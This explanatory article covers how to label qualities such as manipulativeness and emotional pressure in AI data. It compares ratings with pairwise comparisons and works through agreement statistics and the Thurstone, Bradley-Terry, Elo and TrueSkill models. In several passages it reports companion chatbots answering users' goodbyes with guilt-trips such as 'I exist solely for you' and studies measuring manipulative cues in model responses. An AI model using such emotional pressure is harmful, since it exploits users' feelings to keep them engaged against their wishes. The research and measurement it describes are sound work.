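# Pairwise comparisons and absolute ratings for labeling manipulativeness, emotional pressure and similar qualities in AI data

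## The two kinds of question an annotator can be asked

Data labeling, or annotation, means attaching a judgment to each text in a collection used to train, test or study an AI system. Some labels are easy to check, such as whether a message contains a phone number. Others concern qualities like manipulativeness, emotional pressure or flattery, which nobody can observe directly, so annotators have to infer them from the text. Social scientists call such a quality a construct. An item is the message, response or whole conversation that the annotator labels.

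Annotators can answer two kinds of question about a construct. In an absolute rating, the annotator judges how much of the construct one item shows, usually as a number. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator judges which of two items shows more of it. Annotators are traditionally people, but developers now often prompt a language model to do the job and call it a language-model judge.

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot, the kind of app people talk to for friendship or comfort, that it's time to log off. The chatbot might give one of three replies: (A) a plain farewell, (B) "Leaving already?" or (C) "I'll be so lonely without you". De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 goodbyes to six real companion apps and got back similar lines, such as "You're leaving already?" and "I exist solely for you". Most readers would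 probably rank A as the least manipulative and C as the most. It is harder to settle how much pressure each reply exerts, and whether B exerts any.

### Why these qualities are hard to label

Part of the trouble is that the boundary is vague. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found no consensus definition of manipulation, with notions of it depending on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. If manipulation needs intent, an annotator judging reply C must first decide whether a chatbot can have any. If it needs covertness, C may not qualify, since its plea is made openly. If it needs harm, the answer depends on how C affects the user, whom the annotator has never met.

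Defining manipulation helps annotators but doesn't settle every case. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason. It separates manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts someone's options, and counts deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. But many conversations mix rational and manipulative persuasion, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) concedes that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. Its example is a fitness coach who argues from proven health benefits. If the same coach added a remark about letting people down, an annotator would judge the two parts of the message differently.

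Context also affects the right label, since "Leaving already?" can be a joke or a reproach depending on who says it. In the labeling for *BenSyc* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in Bengali conversations, annotators saw a Reddit post and one comment on it, without the rest of the thread. They struggled with sarcasm, joking hostility and comments that mixed support with criticism, and they dropped the examples they still couldn't resolve after long discussion. Dropping them made the labels cleaner, but it also made the dataset less ambiguous than the conversations it came from.

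The most fundamental difficulty is that annotators' judgments cannot be checked against anything outside them. A guessed temperature can be checked with a thermometer, but Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that abstract concepts have no directly observable and universally accepted labels.

The obvious substitute, the effect on people, works badly. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran experiments with 10,101 participants. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue when the researchers told it to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet participants' beliefs and behavior often changed no more with the explicit instruction than with the hidden goal alone. Appeals to guilt and fear were even associated with less change.

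De Freitas and colleagues collected two possible measures of a chatbot's manipulativeness, continued use of the app and backlash against it, and the two rank the same tactics in opposite order. When a chatbot answered a goodbye with "before you go, I want to say one more thing", participants sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. When it said "I exist solely for you" and pleaded with them to stay, they sent 0.93, the fewest for any of the five tactics tested. A separate sample read the same lines and rated how likely they would be to quit the app, on a 100-point scale. The plea scored 70, while the "one more thing" line scored 43, slightly below the neutral farewell's 46.

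### The formats

In practice, annotators see five main question formats. The sample questions below use the farewell example, and the last row adds an unspecified fourth reply, D.

| Format | Sample question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Does reply C put emotional pressure on the user? | Yes |
| Numbered rating | How much emotional pressure does reply C put on the user, from 1 (none) to 7 (extreme)? | 5 |
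| Pairwise comparison | Which reply puts more emotional pressure on the user, B or C? | C |
| Full ranking | Put replies A, B and C in order, from least to most emotional pressure. | A, B, C |
| Best-worst scaling | Of replies A, B, C and D, which puts the most emotional pressure on the user, and which the least? | Most C, least A |

Annotators judge one item at a time in the first two formats and compare items in the other three. Comparisons don't show whether any of the replies is acceptable. Researchers give language-model judges nearly the same questions. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) prompted models either to score one response from 1 to 7 or to choose between responses A and B, with an option for a tie.

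The formats differ a lot in how many judgments they can require. One hundred items need one hundred ratings per annotator, but they form 4,950 pairs, so researchers who use comparisons usually collect only some of them. Best-worst scaling gets several comparisons from one screen. If an annotator picks C as the most pressuring of four replies and A as the least, then C ranks above A, B and D, and both B and D rank above A. These two choices settle every pair except B and D, or five of the six. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, report that the method usually requires 1.5 to 2 four-item sets per item, or 150 to 200 sets for a hundred items. They also observe that annotators rate an item by comparing it with others held in memory. Anyone who scores the word "good", for example, has to keep it above "okay" and below "great".

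AI papers often call a single numbered rating a "Likert scale", as Tripathi and colleagues do for their 1-to-7 score. Strictly, a Likert scale is a set of statements that people rate by how much they agree, and the researcher adds up or averages the ratings. The psychologist Rensis Likert devised it that way in 1932. De Freitas and colleagues measured guilt in roughly this way, with three statements about remorse, guilt and wanting to apologize. The difference matters because combining answers to several questions partly cancels out quirks in the wording of any one of them.

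### Same opinion, different numbers

Suppose a strict annotator, who gives high ratings sparingly, and a lenient one both think reply C puts more pressure on the user than reply B.

| | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 2 | 3 |
| Lenient annotator | 5 | 7 |

Now suppose each annotator has time to rate only one reply. The strict annotator gets C and gives it a 3. The lenient annotator gets B and gives it a 5. By these ratings, B is more pressuring than C, but both annotators would have chosen C if asked to compare the two directly.

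Annotator severity is the tendency to rate the same items higher or lower than other people do, and it can be large. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), annotators judged whether user turns in chats sounded natural, and the share each annotator called natural ranged from 11.9% to 100%.

Ratings can be corrected for severity afterwards if someone knows how much stricter one annotator is than the other. Adding 3 to all of the strict annotator's ratings turns C's 3 into a 6 and puts it back above B, but we can only learn that the number is 3 if the two annotators have labeled some of the same items, or if each has labeled enough similar ones. Even then, adding 3 isn't a perfect correction, because the lenient annotator rates B and C 2 points apart and the strict one rates them 1 point apart, so the ratings need to be stretched as well as shifted. Real people's ratings may need a more complicated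 correction. Wang and Shah (2018) describe the same problem with a lenient and a stringent reviewer in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. They quote the program chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful".

Wang and Shah prove that raw scores from different people are useful for more than the order they imply. Suppose annotators are assigned to replies at random. Half the time the strict annotator gives B a 2 and the lenient one gives C a 7, a gap of 5 in the right direction. The other half, the lenient annotator gives B a 5 and the strict one gives C a 3, a gap of 2 in the wrong direction. Always picking the higher-scored reply is therefore right half the time, no better than chance. But the gap is larger when the order is correct, so a rule that picks the higher-scored reply more often when the gap is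 wide does better. One of their rules picks it with probability $\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right)$, where $g$ is the gap. That probability is 11/12 for the gap of 5 and 5/6 for the gap of 2, so the rule correctly picks C about 54% of the time. Their proof covers any distortion, provided each annotator's scores rise with the construct. Asking one person to look at both replies is still much better.

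Annotators also disagree with themselves. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers rate how positive or negative English words and phrases were on a nine-point scale. They showed workers 180 of the terms twice, minutes to days apart. In 37% of cases, the worker gave the term a different rating the second time. The typical change was a little over one point.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement, reliability and validity are different things, though people casually use the words interchangeably. Agreement is how often different annotators give the same answer about the same item or pair. Reliability is how similar the final scores would be with different annotators or different judgments. Validity is how well the scores measure the intended construct rather than something else.

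The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of matching answers, and it flatters easy tasks. Say two annotators each flag 10% of replies as manipulative, entirely at random. They will still match on 82% of replies, nearly always because both said no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $P_o$ the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance, in the notation of James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*,

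$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

If these two match on 88% of replies, kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), pairs of annotators matched on 68% of yes/no flags about influence tactics, with a kappa of 0.27. Kappa can also understate agreement. When nearly all items belong in one category, chance agreement is so high that a few mismatches bring kappa close to zero. This may be part of why *Useless but Safe?* reports a kappa of 0.057 on a set of turns, most of which a majority of annotators called natural.

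Chance agreement also differs between formats. Two people answering at random agree half the time when choosing between B and C, and one time in seven on a seven-point scale, so raw agreement percentages from the two formats are not comparable.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators by counting agreeing pairs. If two of three people say yes and one says no, one pair out of three agrees. It requires the same number of labels for every item, which large projects rarely collect. Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated even when some labels are missing. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared distances, ratings of 2 and 3 have a disagreement of 1, while ratings of 2 and 7 have a disagreement of 25. This suits numbered ratings far better than counting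 both pairs as equal mismatches.

Rank correlation (usually Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau) measures only whether two lists put the items in the same order. It runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. The strict and lenient annotators above would score 1 even though they never give an item the same number, which is why James warns against reading a correlation as agreement. Kendall's W is used when more than two people rank the same items. It is calculated from how widely the items' total ranks spread, and runs from 0 for no common trend to 1 for unanimity. If two annotators order the farewells A, B, C and a third orders them A, C, B, W is 0.78.

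Split-half reliability measures how consistent the final scores are. The researcher randomly divides all the annotations into two halves, computes a score for every item from each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated this 100 times and averaged the correlations. The result can be high even when individual annotators agree poorly, because averaging cancels noise. If single annotators' ratings correlate at 0.3, the standard formula gives a correlation of about 0.81 between two averages of ten annotators each. So one paper can report a reliability of 0.81 and another an agreement of 0.3 when their annotators are equally noisy.

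None of these statistics measures validity. If every annotator uses "sounds sad" as the test for emotional pressure, agreement will be excellent and the two halves will match, but the scores will measure sadness. Low agreement can also come from real ambiguity in the text rather than careless work. Because there is no direct way to measure these qualities, Wallach and colleagues recommend collecting several kinds of indirect evidence, including whether the scores look reasonable to people who know the subject, whether they track other measures of the same construct, and whether they differ from measures of related constructs, such as sadness.

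### What the numbers allow

A label of 6 usually doesn't mean twice as much of a quality as a label of 3. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what one can do to the numbers without losing information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains.

On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness from 1 to 10, only the order of the numbers matters, so any relabeling that preserves the order is equally valid. A single 1-to-7 rating is arguably ordinal too, since nothing guarantees that the step from 5 to 6 is as big as the step from 6 to 7. Relabeling can then change which of two replies has the higher average. Suppose one reply gets two 4s and another gets a 1 and a 6. The first has the higher mean, 4 against 3.5. If we relabel 6 as 9 and 7 as 10, the order stays the same, but the second reply now has the higher mean, 5 against 4. Researchers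 routinely average ratings anyway, often without much harm, but this assumes equal steps.

On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, the steps are equal but the zero is arbitrary, so differences are meaningful but ratios aren't. Stevens's absolute scales, which include counts and probabilities, allow no relabeling at all. The share of annotators who answer yes to "Is this reply manipulative?" is on an absolute scale in this sense, though it measures the reply only indirectly, through the annotators' verdicts. In labeling work, people use "absolute scale" more loosely for any scale whose points have a fixed meaning, such as one where zero means no emotional pressure. An absolute rating isn't necessarily on such a scale, since the strict annotator's 3 and the lenient annotator's 7 were both absolute ratings of the same reply.

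A single pairwise comparison gives the order of two items but not the distance between them. Many comparisons together can also give distances. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to turn comparisons into scores, places items on an interval scale, where differences between scores are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary.

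## How comparisons are turned into intensity scores

If annotators always agreed, comparisons would give an order but no distances. Suppose 15 people compare farewells B and C, and all 15 say C puts more pressure on the user. C is higher, but the gap could be slight or enormous. If 10 pick C and 5 pick B, the two are probably close. The standard models turn the size of the majority into a distance.

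### Thurstone's noisy impressions

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), explained why the size of a majority is informative. His examples included the excellence of handwriting samples and children's drawings, which no instrument can measure. He proposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. Impressions of farewell B vary around one typical value, and impressions of farewell C vary around another. In each comparison, the farewell that makes the stronger impression wins. If the typical values are close, the two ranges of impressions overlap a lot, and B wins fairly often even though C is usually stronger.

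Thurstone took the scatter to be normal (bell-shaped), which gives his law:

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two items' typical values, which are their latent intensities. The $\sigma$s measure how widely each item's impressions scatter, and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions in a single judgment. A table of the normal curve converts item 1's observed share of wins into $x_{12}$. A share of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1.

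If $r$ can differ from pair to pair, the full equation always has more unknowns than there are pairs to estimate them from. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that every item has the same scatter and that the two impressions are uncorrelated. With the scatter as the unit of measurement, the law becomes $S_1 - S_2 = 1.414\,x_{12}$. If 10 of 15 annotators pick C over B, the share is two-thirds, $x$ is 0.43, and C scores 0.61 units above B. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling".

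### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley had come to the problem through taste tests, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the same formula for chess players in the late 1920s. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $\alpha_i$, and the probability that it beats item $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \alpha_j}.$$

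An item with twice another's strength wins two comparisons out of three. The latent intensity $\lambda_i$ is the natural logarithm of the strength, so

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j.$$

The Bradley-Terry model differs from Thurstone's Case V only in the shape of the noise. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) offer one way to picture this difference in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. If an impression is the average of many small sensations, the noise is normal and Thurstone's model follows, whereas the Bradley-Terry model follows if the impression is the strongest of those sensations. They add that the two models usually give very similar results.

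The Bradley-Terry model is easier to work by hand, because its odds multiply. Suppose 15 annotators judge each pair of farewells.

| Comparison | Result | Odds | Difference in latent intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 10–5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| C over B | 10–5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| C over A | 12–3 | 4 | 1.39 |

Only differences between scores matter, so we can set A's score to 0. B's score is then the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and C's is twice that logarithm, about 1.39. These scores use only the first two rows, so we can test them against the third. If B has twice A's strength and C has twice B's, then C has four times A's. Annotators should therefore pick C over A four times in five, or 12 times out of 15, and they did. Thurstone's model, given the same first two rows, predicts 12.1, which is too close to 12 to tell the two models apart with data like these.

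If C had beaten A only 9–6, no three intensities could reproduce all three results. The best fit puts farewells A, B and C at 0, 0.37 and 0.73. It predicts that B beats A 8.9 times instead of 10, and that C beats A 10.1 times instead of 9.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gives a chi-squared test for whether such misses are too large to be chance. In this case the statistic is 1.1, far below the usual cutoff of 3.8, so 15 annotators per pair are too few to reject the model. If 150 annotators per pair gave the same percentages, the statistic would be 11, and the model would clearly be wrong. (If A had actually beaten C, the majority judgments would form a cycle.)

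### Fitting the model

With more than a handful of items, the results almost never line up exactly. Researchers then look for the intensities that make the observed answers most probable. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times item $i$ beat item $j$, the probability of all the answers together, called the likelihood, is proportional to

$$L = \prod_{i<j} p_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}}\,(1 - p_{ij})^{\,c_{ji}}.$$

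For the farewells, the fitted intensities make the 45 answers about 98 times as probable as they would be if all three farewells were equally pressuring.

At the maximum, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 8 comparisons, B won 15 and C won 22. These totals, together with how many times each pair met, are all that the fit depends on. Bradley describes a simple procedure for finding the strengths. Start with any guess, then replace each strength with

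$$\alpha_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\alpha_i + \alpha_j)},$$

where $W_i$ is the item's total wins and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ and $j$ met. Rescale the strengths to add up to 1 and repeat. Starting from one-third each, the first round gives the farewells strengths of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49. Further rounds approach 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57, which are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4.

Scores that fit the judgments exactly can still be imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.4 for the gap between A and C, and from −0.2 to 1.6 for the gap between A and B. The second interval includes zero, so these 45 judgments don't establish that B is more pressuring than A.

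### Ties

The basic model has no room for "about the same", but annotators often want to give that answer. Statisticians have two main ways to allow it. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that an annotator declares a tie whenever the two impressions differ by less than some threshold. Davidson (1970) added a third outcome directly. As Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, set it out, the probabilities of "$i$ wins", "$j$ wins" and "tie" are in the proportions

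$$\alpha_i \;:\; \alpha_j \;:\; \delta\sqrt{\alpha_i\alpha_j},$$

where $\delta$ controls how common ties are. In both models, ties are most likely between equal items.

Suppose two equally pressuring farewells tie a third of the time. The models' predictions then differ for C, which has a strength of 4, against A, which has a strength of 1.

| | C wins | Tie | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 67% | 22% | 11% |
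| Davidson | 57% | 29% | 14% |

If we ignore the ties, Davidson's model keeps the original odds of 4 to 1, while Rao and Kupper's raises them to 6 to 1. Bradley found that the two models gave very similar results in applications and called the choice between them a matter of intuitive appeal.

Many researchers instead use the shortcut of converting ties into wins. In *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts*, Wu, Tucker and colleagues (2023) had a language model judge which of two tweets expressed more aversion to a political party, and they counted each tie as half a win for each tweet. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) entered each tie as two comparisons, one won by each side, which gives a tie twice the weight of a comparison with a clear winner.

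Counting a tie as half a win for each item works well when ties are rare, but it shrinks the distances between scores when ties are common. Suppose 100 annotators compare B and C, with 10 picking C, 5 picking B and 85 calling it a tie. Davidson's model puts the odds in favor of C at 2 to 1 and accounts for the ties with a large $\delta$. Half-wins give C 52.5 wins and B 47.5, so the odds fall to about 1.1 to 1. Both methods still put the items in the same order if every pair is compared equally often.

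Annotators can also say how much stronger one item is, for example "slightly more" or "much more". Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes models that handle such answers with several thresholds instead of one.

### Rankings of three or more

When an annotator ranks a whole set, the Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the top item from the full set, then the next from those that remain, and so on. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, give the probability of a ranking as

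$$P(i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \dots \succ i_J) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \frac{\alpha_{i_j}}{\alpha_{i_j} + \alpha_{i_{j+1}} + \dots + \alpha_{i_J}}.$$

If items A, B and C have strengths of 1, 2 and 4, an annotator puts C first with probability 4/7 and then B ahead of A with probability 2/3. The order C, B, A therefore has a probability of about 38%, and the reverse order about 5%. With only two items, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

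The model assumes Luce's axiom, that the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on what else is available. Adding a threatening fourth farewell to the screen shouldn't change the odds of choosing B over C, but it might if the threat makes both look harmless. There is some evidence that rankings and pairs can produce the same estimates, at least for taste tests. Bradley mentions a 1961 study that ran both kinds of experiment, using a slightly different model for rankings of three, and found that the estimates agreed.

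### Best-worst scores

Each best-worst answer on four replies settles five pairs, which researchers could feed into a Bradley-Terry model. They would have to remember that the five come from only two choices, so they are not five independent judgments. Most use simple counting instead:

$$\text{score} = \%\,\text{chosen as most} - \%\,\text{chosen as least}.$$

Suppose a reply appears in eight sets and three people judge each set, for 24 judgments in total. If they pick it as the most pressuring 12 times and the least pressuring 3 times, its score is 50% − 12.5%, or 37.5%. Scores can range from −100% to 100%, but researchers often rescale them to run from 0 to 1, which makes this score 0.69.

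Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017), in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, used this design to score 7,097 tweets for anger, fear, joy or sadness. They grouped the tweets into sets of four. Each tweet appeared in eight sets, and no two tweets appeared together more than once, so each was compared with as many others as possible. Three people judged each set. Split-half reliability, measured by rank correlation, ranged from 0.78 for anger to 0.88 for joy.

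Counting, unlike a Bradley-Terry fit, doesn't adjust for how intense the other items in a set are. "Leaving already?" will rarely be chosen as "most pressuring" if it keeps appearing with desperate pleas, but it will be chosen often if it appears with plain farewells. Ideally, each item would be compared with others across the whole range from mild to extreme. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez point out that nobody can arrange this in advance, because the intensities aren't known until the annotation is done. They assigned tweets to sets at random.

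### Which pairs to compare

A collection of $n$ items contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten times as many items means about a hundred times as many pairs. In *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021) scored 5,500 items, each made up of two sentences, for how close the sentences were in meaning. Comparing every item with every other would have taken about 15 million judgments. They instead collected about 22,000 answers on 11,000 best-worst sets, and the resulting scores had a split-half reliability of 0.84.

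When researchers collect only a sample of the pairs, the model can still estimate results for the missing ones, because two items that were never compared with each other may both have been compared with a third. If nobody had compared A with C, the other two results would still imply odds of 4. Bradley analyzes a taste test of four versions of a product, where tasters never compared versions 3 and 4 with each other. The 372 comparisons of the other pairs were enough to score all four, and the scores imply that tasters would choose version 3 over version 4 about 62% of the time. Researchers can't check that prediction without comparing the two versions directly.

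This works only if the comparisons form a connected network. If annotators compare A only with B and C only with D, no chain of judgments links the two pairs, and C could be anywhere relative to A. The argument-quality dataset that Ocampo and colleagues used has no links between topics. It contains 1,271 arguments on 20 topics and 13,952 sampled comparisons, about 22 per argument, all between arguments on the same topic. The comparisons therefore can't show whether an argument on one topic is better than an argument on another. Only one person judged each pair, which let the budget cover more pairs but left no way to calculate agreement between annotators.

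The same problem arises between projects. Cattelan notes that researchers can combine two sets of comparisons only if at least one item appears in both. If two teams label different chatbot conversations for manipulativeness, and one conversation scores 1.5 with the first team while another scores 0.5 with the second, readers can't tell from the scores which is more manipulative. Shared items fix the relative positions of the two scales, but not the point where manipulation begins.

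Even a connected network can fail to give finite scores if the results are too one-sided. If annotators always pick C over A and B, the likelihood keeps rising as C's intensity rises, so the best estimate is infinite. Scores are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. A chain leads from A to C, for instance, if A sometimes beats B and B sometimes beats C. Turner and colleagues found this problem in data from the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American car-racing series, because four drivers finished last in every race they entered.

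Their software adds an imaginary item and gives every real item half a win and half a loss against it. This keeps all the scores finite and pulls them closer together, much as a Bayesian prior does. The effect is small with plenty of data but can be large when each item has only a few comparisons. Another remedy is to include more pairs that are hard to judge, since each item in those pairs wins some of the comparisons.

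### Presentation order

Annotators may favor whichever item they see first. The usual precaution is to show each pair equally often in both orders. This keeps the bias from favoring either item, but it still makes the two look closer than they are. Suppose C's true odds against B are 2, and appearing first doubles an item's odds. C then wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 65%, which gives odds of 1.86 instead of 2.

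If researchers always showed C second, the distortion would be worse, since the two farewells would appear equal. Bradley recommends estimating the order effect as part of the model, which requires the dataset to record which item came first.

### What the models assume

These scores depend on several assumptions that real annotators can violate.

One assumption of Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley-Terry model is that the quality being measured has a single dimension. Under both models, if annotators usually pick B over A and C over B, they must pick C over A at least as often as they make either of those choices. Cattelan points out that this can fail when items have several aspects and different aspects dominate different comparisons. For example, annotators might compare two farewells by how guilty they make the user feel, then compare one of them with a third by how dishonest they are.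 Bradley reported that the Bradley-Terry model usually fitted his food and consumer data well. When it didn't, he often found that one or more products had a characteristic the others lacked.

The models also treat every judgment as independent. That is reasonable if 45 different people made the 45 farewell judgments. But if the same 15 people judged all three pairs, someone who found "Leaving already?" unusually rude would carry that opinion into two comparisons. The data would contain less information than 45 separate opinions, and the confidence intervals calculated earlier could be misleading. Cattelan reviews models that allow for this dependence, but they are harder to fit.

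Another assumption is that noise is equal across items and across annotators. In another 1927 paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone showed how this can fail for items. He imagined three samples, A, B and C, where observers' impressions of each are one and a half times as scattered as their impressions of the one before. Observers choose B over A 71% of the time and C over B equally often, yet the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. A model that assumes equal noise would make the two gaps equal. Impressions of an ambiguous message, which could be a joke or a reproach, are probably more scattered than impressions of a blunt one.

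Comparisons remove differences in severity, since the strict and lenient annotators from the earlier example both pick C over B, but they don't remove differences in how carefully annotators judge. If half the annotators guess at random, an 80% majority falls to 65%, and the apparent gap between A and C drops from 1.39 to 0.62. All the gaps shrink by roughly similar proportions if the same mixture of people judges every pair, but their relative sizes become distorted if the guessers judge some pairs more than others.

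The basic model gives each item a single intensity for all judges. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgments unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices". Bradley gives a small example in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. One judge preferred diet 1 in 1 of 10 comparisons, while the other preferred it in 7 of 10. When their judgments were pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons, and the differences between diets were not significant. In a separate test, the two judges' preferences did differ significantly.

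## Bayesian models of comparisons and of ratings

Maximum likelihood, the fitting method described so far, relies only on the judgments, so it works poorly when each item has few of them. An item that wins every comparison gets an infinite score. Farewell C would get an infinite score after a single win, even though one win is weak evidence that a message is extreme.

Bayesian models avoid this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which intensities are plausible before anyone judges the item. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution updated to reflect the judgments.

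### Priors and shrinkage

Suppose C's latent intensity $\lambda$ has a standard normal prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and C always faces an opponent whose intensity we fix at 0. After $n$ straight wins, the posterior is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda}}\right)^{n} e^{-\lambda^2/2}.$$

The left-hand factor is the Bradley-Terry probability of $n$ wins, which keeps rising with $\lambda$. The right-hand factor comes from the prior and penalizes values far from 0. The two balance at the most probable value, where

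$$\frac{n}{1+e^{\lambda}} = \lambda.$$

| Straight wins | Most probable intensity | Chance of winning implied by that intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.18 | 76% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 100 | 3.36 | 97% |

The prior matters less as judgments accumulate. An item that wins 4 of 5 comparisons and an item that wins 80 of 100 have the same maximum-likelihood score, 1.39. With the prior, they score 0.68 and 1.31. Statisticians call this pull toward the middle shrinkage. Shrinkage can also change the order of items. The item that wins 80 of 100 now ranks above one that wins 5 of 5.

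The analyst chooses the width of the prior, and with little data this choice has a large effect on the scores. Doubling the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the estimate after five straight wins from 1.18 to 2.13. Shrinkage is also a problem when the rare extreme items are the ones that matter. A vicious message with only five comparisons will get too low a score, because the model attributes some of its wins to chance.

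The imaginary item described earlier also works as a prior. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) gives each real item one win and one loss against it. If we fix the imaginary item at 0, these two results multiply the likelihood by a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Five straight wins then give a score of 1.79.

A prior can also use the text itself. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018) scores arguments from online debates with Gaussian process preference learning. This method combines Thurstone's model of comparisons with a prior under which texts with similar features, such as vocabulary and grammar, probably have similar intensities. It can therefore use comparisons of similar arguments to help score an argument that has few comparisons or none.

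The method lost little accuracy when trained on noisy labels. Simpson and Gurevych tested whether it could pick the more convincing of two arguments that it hadn't seen in training. With cleaned training labels, it was right 79% of the time, the same as a support vector machine, while a neural network was right 77% of the time. With raw labels from crowd workers, its accuracy fell to 77%, while the support vector machine's fell to 70% and the neural network's to 73%.

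But scores that use data from similar texts are partly predictions. When the model used only linguistic features, it underrated several arguments that made a logical point but contained spelling and grammar mistakes. A model of manipulativeness could similarly overrate a sincere "I'll miss you" because the phrase shares words with guilt trips.

### Elo and TrueSkill

Many AI evaluations report Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess in 1959. Elo keeps one number for each item and changes it after every comparison. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, used it to rate how biased texts were. Every text starts at 1500. When text 1 meets text 2, its expected result is

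$$E_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_2 - R_1)/400}},$$

and its new rating is $R_1 + 32(S_1 - E_1)$, where $S_1$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A win over an equal adds 16 points, while a win over a much stronger text adds nearly 32.

The formula for $E_1$ is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, but Elo updates the ratings after each result, so the order of results matters. Suppose C beats B ten times and B beats C five times, as in the earlier example. C finishes 6 points ahead of B if C's ten wins come first, and about 165 points ahead if B's five wins come first. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same 15 judgments gives a gap of 120 points regardless of order.

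Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. A saved chatbot message doesn't change, so there is no reason to give the last annotator more influence than the first.

An Elo rating also includes no measure of uncertainty. A text's rating of 1550 could be based on 3 comparisons or 3,000. Chess organizers handle this by treating a rating as provisional until the player has played a set number of games, such as 20.

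Microsoft's TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel described in *TrueSkill* (2006), tracks the uncertainty directly. They built it to match players in online games. Each player, or item, has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which start at 25 and 25/3. After a comparison without ties, the winner's mean rises and the loser's falls:

$$\mu_w \leftarrow \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,v(t), \qquad \mu_l \leftarrow \mu_l - \frac{\sigma_l^2}{c}\,v(t).$$

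Here $c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2$, where $\beta$ is the noise in a single performance, and $t = (\mu_w - \mu_l)/c$. The function $v(t)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $t$ divided by the area to its left. It is large when the result is a surprise. Both standard deviations shrink:

$$\sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2\left[1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,v(t)\,\bigl(v(t)+t\bigr)\right].$$

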